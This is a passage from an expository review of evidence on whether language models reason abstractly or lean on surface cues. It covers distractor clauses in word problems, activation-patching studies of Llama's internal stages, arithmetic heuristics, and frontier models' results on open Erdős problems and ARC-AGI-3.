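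The way researchers present a problem can also hide an ability. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Chinchilla scored no better than chance on simple inferences whose correct conclusions were unbelievable or contained nonsense words. Chinchilla did well on such inferences in the 2024 study, which presented the problems to models and people as similarly as possible. Removing the instructions changed little in that study, so some other difference in the set-up was probably responsible for the improvement.

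### Comparing the mistakes

The kind of mistake a solver makes is often more informative than its error rate, since two solvers can have the same error rate for different reasons. On the card task, people tended to choose the two cards the rule mentioned, such as D and 3. This *matching bias* is very close to what the surface reading predicts for language models, yet the models in Lampinen and colleagues' study showed it less than people did. The models more often chose a card the rule did not apply to, such as the F, along with one of the numbers.

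That contrast depends partly on how the researchers scored the models. They chose the answer whose probability rose most when the model was given the question instead of a neutral prompt, rather than the most probable answer, so that a phrase would not be chosen just because it was common. Without this correction, the models' errors were in some cases closer to the human ones.

People and models differ more clearly in other comparisons. Models answered altered riddles as if they contained tricks, while people mostly read the words literally. People also handled simple letter-string problems with altered alphabets, which the GPT models failed. Human error is a poor defence of the models in these cases, because people did not make the same mistakes on the same questions.

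Making similar mistakes would not prove that people and models reason alike. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effects that people and models share. Models may have copied human errors from their training text, or both may rely on content because it usually leads to the right answer in familiar situations. The study's results fit both explanations. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that some apparent brittleness in models is sensitivity to what people mean when they write mathematics in a particular way.

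For many of the tests in this dispute, the original studies did not measure how people score on the same problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give people the kiwi problem or the other GSM-NoOp problems. Shi and colleagues did not test people on their added sentences, and Yang and colleagues did not test people on their networks of irrelevant quantities. The studies of schoolchildren do not fill this gap, because they used different problems and the children were too young for a useful comparison with a frontier model. A fair comparison would give educated adults the same problems with and without the added clause, allow them paper and enough time, and record their wrong answers as well as their scores.

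## What do the insides of the models show?

Different methods can produce the same right answer, so accuracy alone rarely shows which one a model used. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation between the question and the answer. They have found both general operations and narrow shortcuts, sometimes in the same model.

### Reading and replacing a model's activity

A transformer processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3 8B, 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which every layer updates. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and simple units called neurons then process that information. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

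A *linear probe* multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on examples with known labels, such as whether a problem requires subtraction, and then test the probe on new examples. If the probe labels these accurately, the activation contains that information in a simple form. As with the Othello network, this does not prove that the model uses the information. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the model may store it in a more complicated form or at another token.

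*Activation patching* tests whether the information affects the answer:

1. Run the model on one problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second problem that differs in one respect.
3. At a chosen layer, replace the second run's activation with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the answer to the first problem.

> effect = (patched − second) ÷ (first − second)

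Each term measures the model's preference in that run for the first problem's answer over the second's. Suppose this preference is +4 in the first run, −4 in the second and +2 after patching. The effect is then (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

Patching can show that an activation influences the answer, which a probe cannot. But it transfers everything the activation contains, so researchers can attribute the effect to one feature only if the two problems match in every other way. It also combines activations from two runs, and ordinary text might never produce that combination.

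### Moving an operation from one problem to another

Cheng and colleagues, who had compared models' formulas with their calculations, also patched activations in Llama-3 8B while it answered simple problems without writing any steps. They copied the last token's activation from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7, one layer at a time.

At layers 13 and 14, the copy raised the probability of 18, which is 11 + 7, so it had transferred the addition but not the numbers. From layer 15 onwards, it also transferred the numbers, and by layer 18 the model favoured 8, the answer to the first problem.

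The researchers then copied the activation from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into a problem that required 5 + 3. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 2. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems had unrelated stories. Copying activations from multiplication or division problems into an addition problem also worked.

The letter problem contained no numbers and the other problem did not require subtraction, so an association between particular words and particular answers cannot explain the 2. The model represented subtraction in a form that it could apply to whatever numbers were present. This is strong evidence against the surface reading of how the model *carries out* an operation.

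The evidence is weaker on how the model chooses an operation. Some of the paired problems differed mainly in a verb, such as "buys" or "eats", so the model could have picked the operation from a cue word. The problems also needed only one or two steps, and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Four stages in an 80-layer model

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended this work to longer problems and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They propose that the model goes through four stages, which the problem about Maria's rolls can illustrate:

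1. *Schema abstraction* leaves out Maria and the rolls but keeps the relations: an amount, a multiple of it, an amount removed, and a remainder to find.
2. *Operation planning* produces *n* + *kn* − *s*.
3. *Operand binding* fills in the numbers, giving 12 + 3 × 12 − 20.
4. *Computation* gives 28.

To look for these stages, they examined the token just before the answer in 1,200 variants of *GSM-Symbolic* problems that the model had solved without written steps. They first compared the activations at that token between pairs of problems. At layers 22 and 36, the activations for problems from different templates became less alike, while those for variants of the same template stayed similar. At layer 40, the activations for variants of the same template also became less alike, which suggests that information about each variant's numbers had reached the token.

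Probes showed more clearly what was changing. They were tested on templates that were not in their training data, and chance accuracy was 50%.

| What the probe looked for | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people and things | 0.78 | 0.53 at layer 22 |
| Numbers used in the calculation | Near chance | 0.77 at layer 40 |
| Final answer | Near chance at layer 40 | 0.93 at layer 80 |

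Names were almost impossible to decode from layer 22 onwards, while operators such as + and × became easier to decode. But in probes taken just before the model wrote out its steps, accuracy for names fell only to 0.68 and rose again at layer 40, probably because the text required them. The model seems to leave names out of the calculation but keep them available for writing.

Qu and Gomes used patching to study the model's plan, because the same plan has many correct forms and a probe could not identify it. For example, *n* + *kn* − *s* equals *n*(1 + *k*) − *s*. They paired problems that matched in story, numbers and length, but one problem in each pair required an extra operation. For both problems, they gave the model the written solution to the simpler one. This solution was incomplete for the other problem, so the model should have continued. They then replaced the activation at the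 end of the incomplete solution with the corresponding one from the simpler problem. At layer 30 this had little effect (0.08), but at layer 36 it usually made the model ready to stop and answer (0.88).

The paper reasonably concludes that the model has formed its plan by layer 36, but the experiment measured the model's readiness to stop. A signal that no work remained could have the same effect without containing the whole plan.

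The evidence for the next stage is more direct. The researchers copied the activations for the whole question from one variant of a template to another, where the two could differ only in names and numbers. The effect fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40, because by then the model had mostly taken the numbers it needed from the question.

All four stages were clearest in the problems the model solved without written steps, which were only 24% of the variants. With a chain of thought, it solved 95%. The change at layer 22 was still visible then, but the later stages were harder to separate because the written steps already contained the numbers and the answer.

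### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

Qu and Gomes used the same stages to study NoOp errors. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they wrote new clauses that lowered Llama's accuracy from 95% to 78%. Neutral remarks containing the same numbers lowered it only to 90%, so how a clause used a number mattered more than whether the number was there.

The researchers took pairs in which the model solved the version with the neutral remark but failed the one with the NoOp clause, and replaced the activations over the failed question with those from the solved one. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the model's preference for the right answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect (0.10). The error therefore became fixed in the layers associated with planning, before the model filled in the numbers at layer 40.

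To find the attention heads involved, the researchers located the first sentence of each written solution that used the distractor's number. They calculated how much each head's use of the irrelevant clause raised or lowered the probability of starting that sentence. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads noticeably raised it and 134 lowered it. The researchers doubled the output of these heads on problems the model had failed. The table shows how many of those problems the model then solved, with results for two smaller models.

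| Heads with doubled output | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that lowered use of the clause | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| Those that raised use of the clause | 33% | 37% | 24% |
| Random heads from other layers | 19% | 22% | 21% |

In Llama, strengthening the heads that worked against the clause repaired about half of the errors. Strengthening random heads repaired 19%, so choosing these particular heads added about 32 percentage points. In Qwen, it added only about 5. Doubling the heads that had *favoured* the clause also helped. Qu and Gomes explain that their score measures only a head's direct effect on one token, while doubling a head changes everything it does. They have found heads that affect these errors, but not a mechanism that controls whether the model gets distracted.

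The same heads are essential for solving ordinary problems. When the researchers switched off all 297 in Llama, accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell to 2%. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in other layers.

Two people then classified a sample of the new errors without knowing which heads were off. They attributed 91% of the errors to wrong or missing operations when the planning heads were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so covering the whole city takes 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes. With random heads off, the model chose the right operations but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads off, it answered 398 because it never multiplied by 42.

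These results explain how a model can work abstractly and still be fragile. Llama-3.3-70B leaves out the names, settles on operations and then fills in the values, rather than going straight from familiar words to a likely number. But an irrelevant clause can add a wrong operation, which the later layers then carry out correctly. In the kiwi problem, the arithmetic in 190 − 5 = 185 is correct, but the problem doesn't call for subtracting 5.

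This fits the learned-procedure reading well, because the model could have learned an orderly method from problems in which every fact mattered. It does not settle whether the errors are reasonable interpretations of badly written questions, because a person who thought the small kiwis shouldn't count would also change the plan and then do the arithmetic correctly. The researchers deliberately chose clauses plausible enough to distract, and checked the clauses themselves.

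### Variables that keep traces of the words

Word problems are full of meaningful cues, so researchers have also tested models for abstraction using patterns of arbitrary tokens. Yang and colleagues, who described the three stages of variable-handling heads in Llama3-70B, gave the model two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time.

Their patching test separates a token from its role. "Dog, cup, dog" (pattern ABA) and "cup, dog, dog" (pattern ABB) both end in "dog", but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. The researchers copied the output of particular heads at such tokens from one pattern to the other. When the model had to complete "pen, hat", this moved its answer from "pen" towards "hat". The last token of each example was the same in both runs, so its role must have caused the change.

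Switching off enough of the heads at any of the three stages reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. The researchers had to switch off nearly all of the control heads to get the same result. Scores for the heads at the three stages were almost unrelated to scores for ordinary induction heads, so the two types aren't the same.

However, the variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models, like people, show content effects. It would also allow a name or number to influence a model that had a working method, without determining every answer.

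Small networks trained from scratch can learn either kind of solution to the same task. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, some networks learned from data in which each word always played the same role, A or B. Those with a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules solved new problems of this kind, but failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles, because they had relied on token statistics. Networks with larger vocabularies still solved the reversed problems.

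Varied training also encouraged networks to use variables when words had no fixed role. With 100 words and two rules, patching in the opposite role changed the answer to match the other rule only 5% of the time. With ten rules, it did so 95% of the time. Some networks first learned a method without variables, then developed one with variables after much longer training. The surface reading can therefore be right about only one of two networks that both score well on new problems from the usual test.

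*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* examines how abstraction develops during a long chain of thought. In one version of Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block. As QwQ-32B worked, its activations for each misleading name became more similar to those for the misleading names that other versions give the same action. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Activations for words that fill the same place in similar sentences might become more alike anyway, so this alone does not show that the model was using the words' new meanings.

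The researchers therefore averaged the later activations across different names for each action and added the result to the model's activations early in its reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points at the two layers where the gain was statistically significant, although it rose by 11 points for one set of names. Adding random values at one of those layers did not help. This is evidence that the new representations contribute to solving the problems, but they explain only a small part of the model's success.

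The old meanings also kept interfering. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 48% across the sets of misleading names and was lowest for the gardening terms "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". When the base model read QwQ's chains of thought, its activations changed in nearly the same way. Reward training therefore doesn't seem to have created this ability to adapt, but it may have taught the model to write enough text to use it.

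### Many narrow rules for 226 − 68

A model can represent subtraction abstractly and still lack a general method for subtracting. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models answer short calculations such as 226 − 68. They focused on Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

The researchers used patching to find the parts of the model that mattered, then recorded which calculations activated individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to different patterns in the numbers. Each had a small effect, and together they made 158 the most likely answer.

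In a simplified, invented example, a model is asked to subtract 68 from 226. One neuron makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely, another does the same for even numbers, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Together they make 158, 168 and 178 the most likely answers, and further rules about the two numbers in the question could decide between them. None of these neurons does the subtraction, borrows from the next column or stores the problem with its answer.

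About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, which they call *heuristics*. They conclude that the model neither follows a general algorithm nor memorises individual sums. The model cannot have a separate neuron for each sum, because there are about half a million additions of whole numbers with totals up to 1,000, and the researchers analysed only 3,200 neurons for each operation.

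These rules depend on particular ranges and types of number token, so they fit the surface reading better than ordinary column arithmetic would. But they aren't a table of frequent answers, because they respond to relations between the numbers and can combine to handle a pair even if its numbers never occurred together in training.

Nikankin and colleagues' results are also consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results. Both groups studied versions of Llama-3 8B. Cheng and colleagues found that the operation appeared around layer 13 and the calculation began around layer 18. Nikankin and colleagues found that the answer became readable from layer 16 onwards, in the layers containing the narrow rules. The model could choose an operation in a form that works across stories and then use a collection of narrow rules to calculate the result. This would help explain why larger numbers worsened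 the performance of some models that had chosen the right method.

### Copying the last number

Written steps can make these weaknesses matter less, but they also introduce another shortcut. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested how three small models get the final answer after writing a solution. For problems that each model had solved, Liu altered the written solution and asked the model for the final answer.

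| Written solution supplied | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Changing the intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the right answer remained. Replacing the answer had a very large effect, even when all the work before it was correct. When Liu removed the answer, Qwen could complete about 40% of the solutions. Qwen could therefore sometimes finish the calculation itself, but it rarely did so when there was a number to copy.

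In another test, Liu added a wrong number after a correct solution. Qwen and Llama gave that number as their answer 87% to 95% of the time. They copied it much less often when the text introduced it as a note instead of an answer, so position was not the only cue. A person given a finished solution might also report its last line without checking it.

These results show that a correct final answer need not depend on the steps written above it. But they concern only how the models read off the answer. Liu did not test how the models produce the steps, and makes no claim about it. A model could calculate 12 + 36 − 20 = 28 and then copy the 28 as its answer, so evidence of copying is not evidence that the model didn't calculate.

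Larger models also copied the added wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so only about 10% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 5% and 32% of the time, depending on the number. A shortcut found in a model with 1 billion parameters therefore may not govern a frontier model's behavior.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because they can send prompts and read the replies but can't save or replace activations or switch off attention heads. The companies can examine their own models, and outsiders depend on what the companies publish.

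The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and most are not reasoning models. The internal details vary even among these models. Strengthening selected attention heads fixed many NoOp errors in Llama, but in Qwen it helped little more than random changes did. A frontier model that solves planning tasks with meaningless names may use variables like those in Llama3-70B, but we can't tell from its answers alone.

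## How do models do on problems with no published answer?

Results on altered school problems are weak evidence of how models do on problems with a new structure or no known solution. To test that, researchers use open problems, which nobody has solved, and private problems, whose authors know the answers but keep them off the internet. A model cannot have memorised a published solution to either kind.

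This only works if the problem is actually unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* traces the claim to a misreading of a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The site listed a problem as "open" if Thomas Bloom, who runs it, did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

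Testing a model on a truly open problem still leaves several factors uncontrolled. The training text may contain most of the ideas that a solution needs, even if nobody has combined them. A company may try many problems and announce only its successes, and its staff may steer the model towards a solution. A model with a proof checker can discard wrong attempts until one passes. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many.

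### Sixty-eight problems and one budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, fixed the list of problems in advance to remove some of this uncertainty. In August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 open problems on his site. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

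Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. It could run programs and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget.

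The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. These attempts don't count towards its score, but they raised the number of conjectures it resolved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
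| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. The total cost was over $220,000.

Problem 126 is about how many primes divide at least one of the pairwise sums of *n* different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it grows faster. Astra proved that it does, using what appear to be three different arguments in four attempts. The arguments give lower bounds of about *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2) primes. If the model had been repeating a proof from an obscure source, its answers would probably have been more alike.

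The proof for problem 548 is short enough to outline. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, provided that *n* is at least *k*. Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

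1. Put the graph's points in any order, then choose a later point that shares an edge with the first one. In a graph with *m* edges, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this.
2. If the graph does not contain a particular tree with *k* points, a separate argument shows that there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways.
3. Therefore 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

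Counting something in two ways is a standard technique, but a model that had learned it still had to find the right thing to count, which was the difficult part.

Defenders of the surface reading can't fully explain Astra's results by saying that it writes plausible-looking proofs and Lean rejects the bad ones. Lean's checks are why no wrong proof survives, but they don't explain why Astra finds a correct one so soon. A proof that involved just 100 choices between two equally plausible continuations would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and no model could try more than a tiny fraction of them in 72 hours. Checking parts of the proof separately would shorten the search enormously, but the model would first have to divide the problem into useful parts.

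The 3% score may understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code derived an established result that Lean's library did not yet include.

The list has also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, when the page was last updated. None of the models Epoch AI had tested had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned these solutions in training.

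### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. One contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected or clarified the manuscripts' claims.

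About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about OpenAI's August results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one that was formally verified.

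Even if most of the proofs are correct, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a meaningful success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

Some mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. This matters because it is easier to find a question that suits a method than a method that suits a given question. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

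Bloom's list provides a better check because he chose the problems before the release, so the model could not have selected them to fit its methods. Epoch AI credits the release with solving many of them. But OpenAI did not work within Epoch AI's budget or one-attempt limit, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

A model's correct proof may also rely on other people's ideas. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Until someone settles that dispute, the proof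 is poor evidence of how much a model can discover without recent human work.

### Private problems and unfamiliar games

With a private problem, unlike an open one, the author already knows that a solution exists. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never posted online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and had thirty experts review the solutions without knowing who had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

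The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026. OpenAI reports the 98% score for Astra, and Epoch AI corrected errors in the set between the two scores. The test checks final answers rather than proofs, so a model can score well with an incomplete argument. But a model that relied on remembered answers should do badly if the answers have stayed private.

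ARC-AGI-3 is further from written mathematics. It requires a model to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, work out their rules and goals, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, the score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games.

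| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to save | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, while the adapter shows what Astra can do when it keeps more of its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none. Much of Astra's apparent failure to understand the games therefore came from losing track of what had already happened.

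Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. A model could hardly get a game's rules from familiar phrases when it has to discover them by playing. But a company can train a model on many similar games, so a general routine for testing moves and recording their effects might be enough to score well. High scores on these games are therefore much harder to explain on the surface reading than on the learned-procedure reading.

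### When a familiar puzzle gets longer

The best-known evidence of a limit comes from puzzles that grow longer without needing a new idea. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models at Apple on four such puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

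> 2ⁿ − 1 moves

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of these failures were caused by flaws in the test. The models had to list every move, and at five tokens per move, the solution for fifteen disks would take about 164,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted those cases as failures.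 When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, the models did well.

These objections apply to the largest puzzles but not the smaller ones. Listing the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only about 5,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of roughly 1% per move. At that rate, it would complete all 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003). A model could therefore have learned the method and still almost never finish. Asking the model for a program instead avoids this problem, but that program is in many textbooks.

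The river puzzle is more revealing because Claude failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves, even though it could solve the five-disk tower in 31. Output limits and accumulating errors cannot explain why the shorter puzzle was harder. The Apple researchers suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle were rare online. If so, the contrast fits the learned-procedure reading.

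In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues tested models on invented grammars, whose rules the models could not have memorised. They gave models a grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, if one rule produces "ab" and another puts an "a" before and a "b" after anything already produced, the grammar allows "aabb" but not "aab". Accuracy fell as the grammars and strings grew, and was close to chance on the hardest cases. The models seemed to switch from applying the rules to using shortcuts.

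Newer models can handle much longer tasks. In the planning tests with renamed actions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the Blocksworld tasks without tools, from a set that included problems with hundreds of blocks. The collapse of earlier models therefore can't be treated as a fixed limit on language models. But these tests differ from the ones that revealed the weaknesses in 2025, so those weaknesses may remain.

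Long problems and novel problems are also hard for different reasons, so a model can fail to move ten disks and still prove the result about trees. Moving ten disks takes the same idea as moving three, repeated without a mistake. The proof is short but requires an idea that people had missed for decades.

### What was new in the unit-distance solution?

To find out how much of a solution is new, mathematicians have to compare it with the literature. They have done this most thoroughly for the unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly 1 apart among *n* points on a plane.

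Points evenly spaced in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs. In 1946, Erdős did better with a square grid. On a large grid with whole-number coordinates, the point (0, 0) has twelve other points exactly 5 away, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1. On larger grids, other distances give even more pairs per point, but the total is still only *n* times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

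The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked the proof and gave a simpler version. Its main steps are:

1. Treat each grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Points can now be added and multiplied.
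2. Replace these numbers with a richer number system, in which each number corresponds to *f* points on *f* separate planes. Keep the numbers whose points all lie within a fixed distance of the centre, and use one of the planes for the final arrangement.
3. Find many numbers of size 1 in this system. Adding one of them to a number moves its point by exactly 1.
4. Use a series of systems in which *f* grows, without increasing the fixed distance.

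The last step gives the improvement. Suppose the arrangement has at most *C*^*f* points, and each has on average at least *b*^*f* others exactly 1 away, where *b* is greater than 1. Then

> *b*^*f* = (*C*^*f*)^ε ≥ *n*^ε, where ε = log *b* ÷ log *C*

If *b* were 2 and *C* were 1,000, ε would be about 0.1. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero disproves the conjecture.

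Most of the parts already existed. Mathematicians knew how to build a suitable series of number systems and had used such systems to design codes and pack spheres. The method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new steps were letting *f* grow in this problem and combining the parts.

That step was easy to miss. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that the most natural generalisation keeps the number system fixed and takes more and more points from it. This gives essentially Erdős's original result for any system, so there is no hint that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He thought of letting the complexity grow, but considered this daunting and likely to fail.

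The prevailing view in the literature was that the conjecture was true, so a model that followed the most common statements about it should have tried to prove it. Yet Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reports that most of it consisted of attempts to construct a counterexample. Training may have given the model a general habit of looking for constructions, but that would be a learned strategy rather than an association with the wording of this problem. Token-level regularities could explain very little here beyond how the model recalled particular facts and techniques.

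### Can recombining known methods explain the rest?

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts with the right backgrounds would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one. Bloom argues that the discovery required several unlikely things at once: interest in the problem, a serious attempt to disprove the conjecture, patience with an unpromising construction, and knowledge of a distant field. A model with broad knowledge and plenty of time has an advantage in such cases.

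Timothy Gowers proposes a way to compare the difficulty of proofs by asking how much help an expert would need to find them. Suppose that a hint of *k* bits would let the expert reconstruct a proof in time *t*. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible one, so a rough measure of difficulty is

> 2^*k* + *t*

A ten-bit hint has 1,024 possible values and a thirty-bit hint has about a billion. For the unit-distance problem, useful hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying increasingly complicated number systems. Gowers guesses the complete set of hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer set, because it used several surprising ideas.

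The strict version of the learned-procedure reading limits a model to familiar kinds of problem. The unit-distance solution counts against this version because it combined known methods in a way that nobody had used for this problem. A defender could broaden the reading to include generalising an example, searching distant fields and testing combinations as learned procedures. This broader reading is plausible and would also describe much human mathematics, but it loses most of what distinguished it from the abstract-computation reading.

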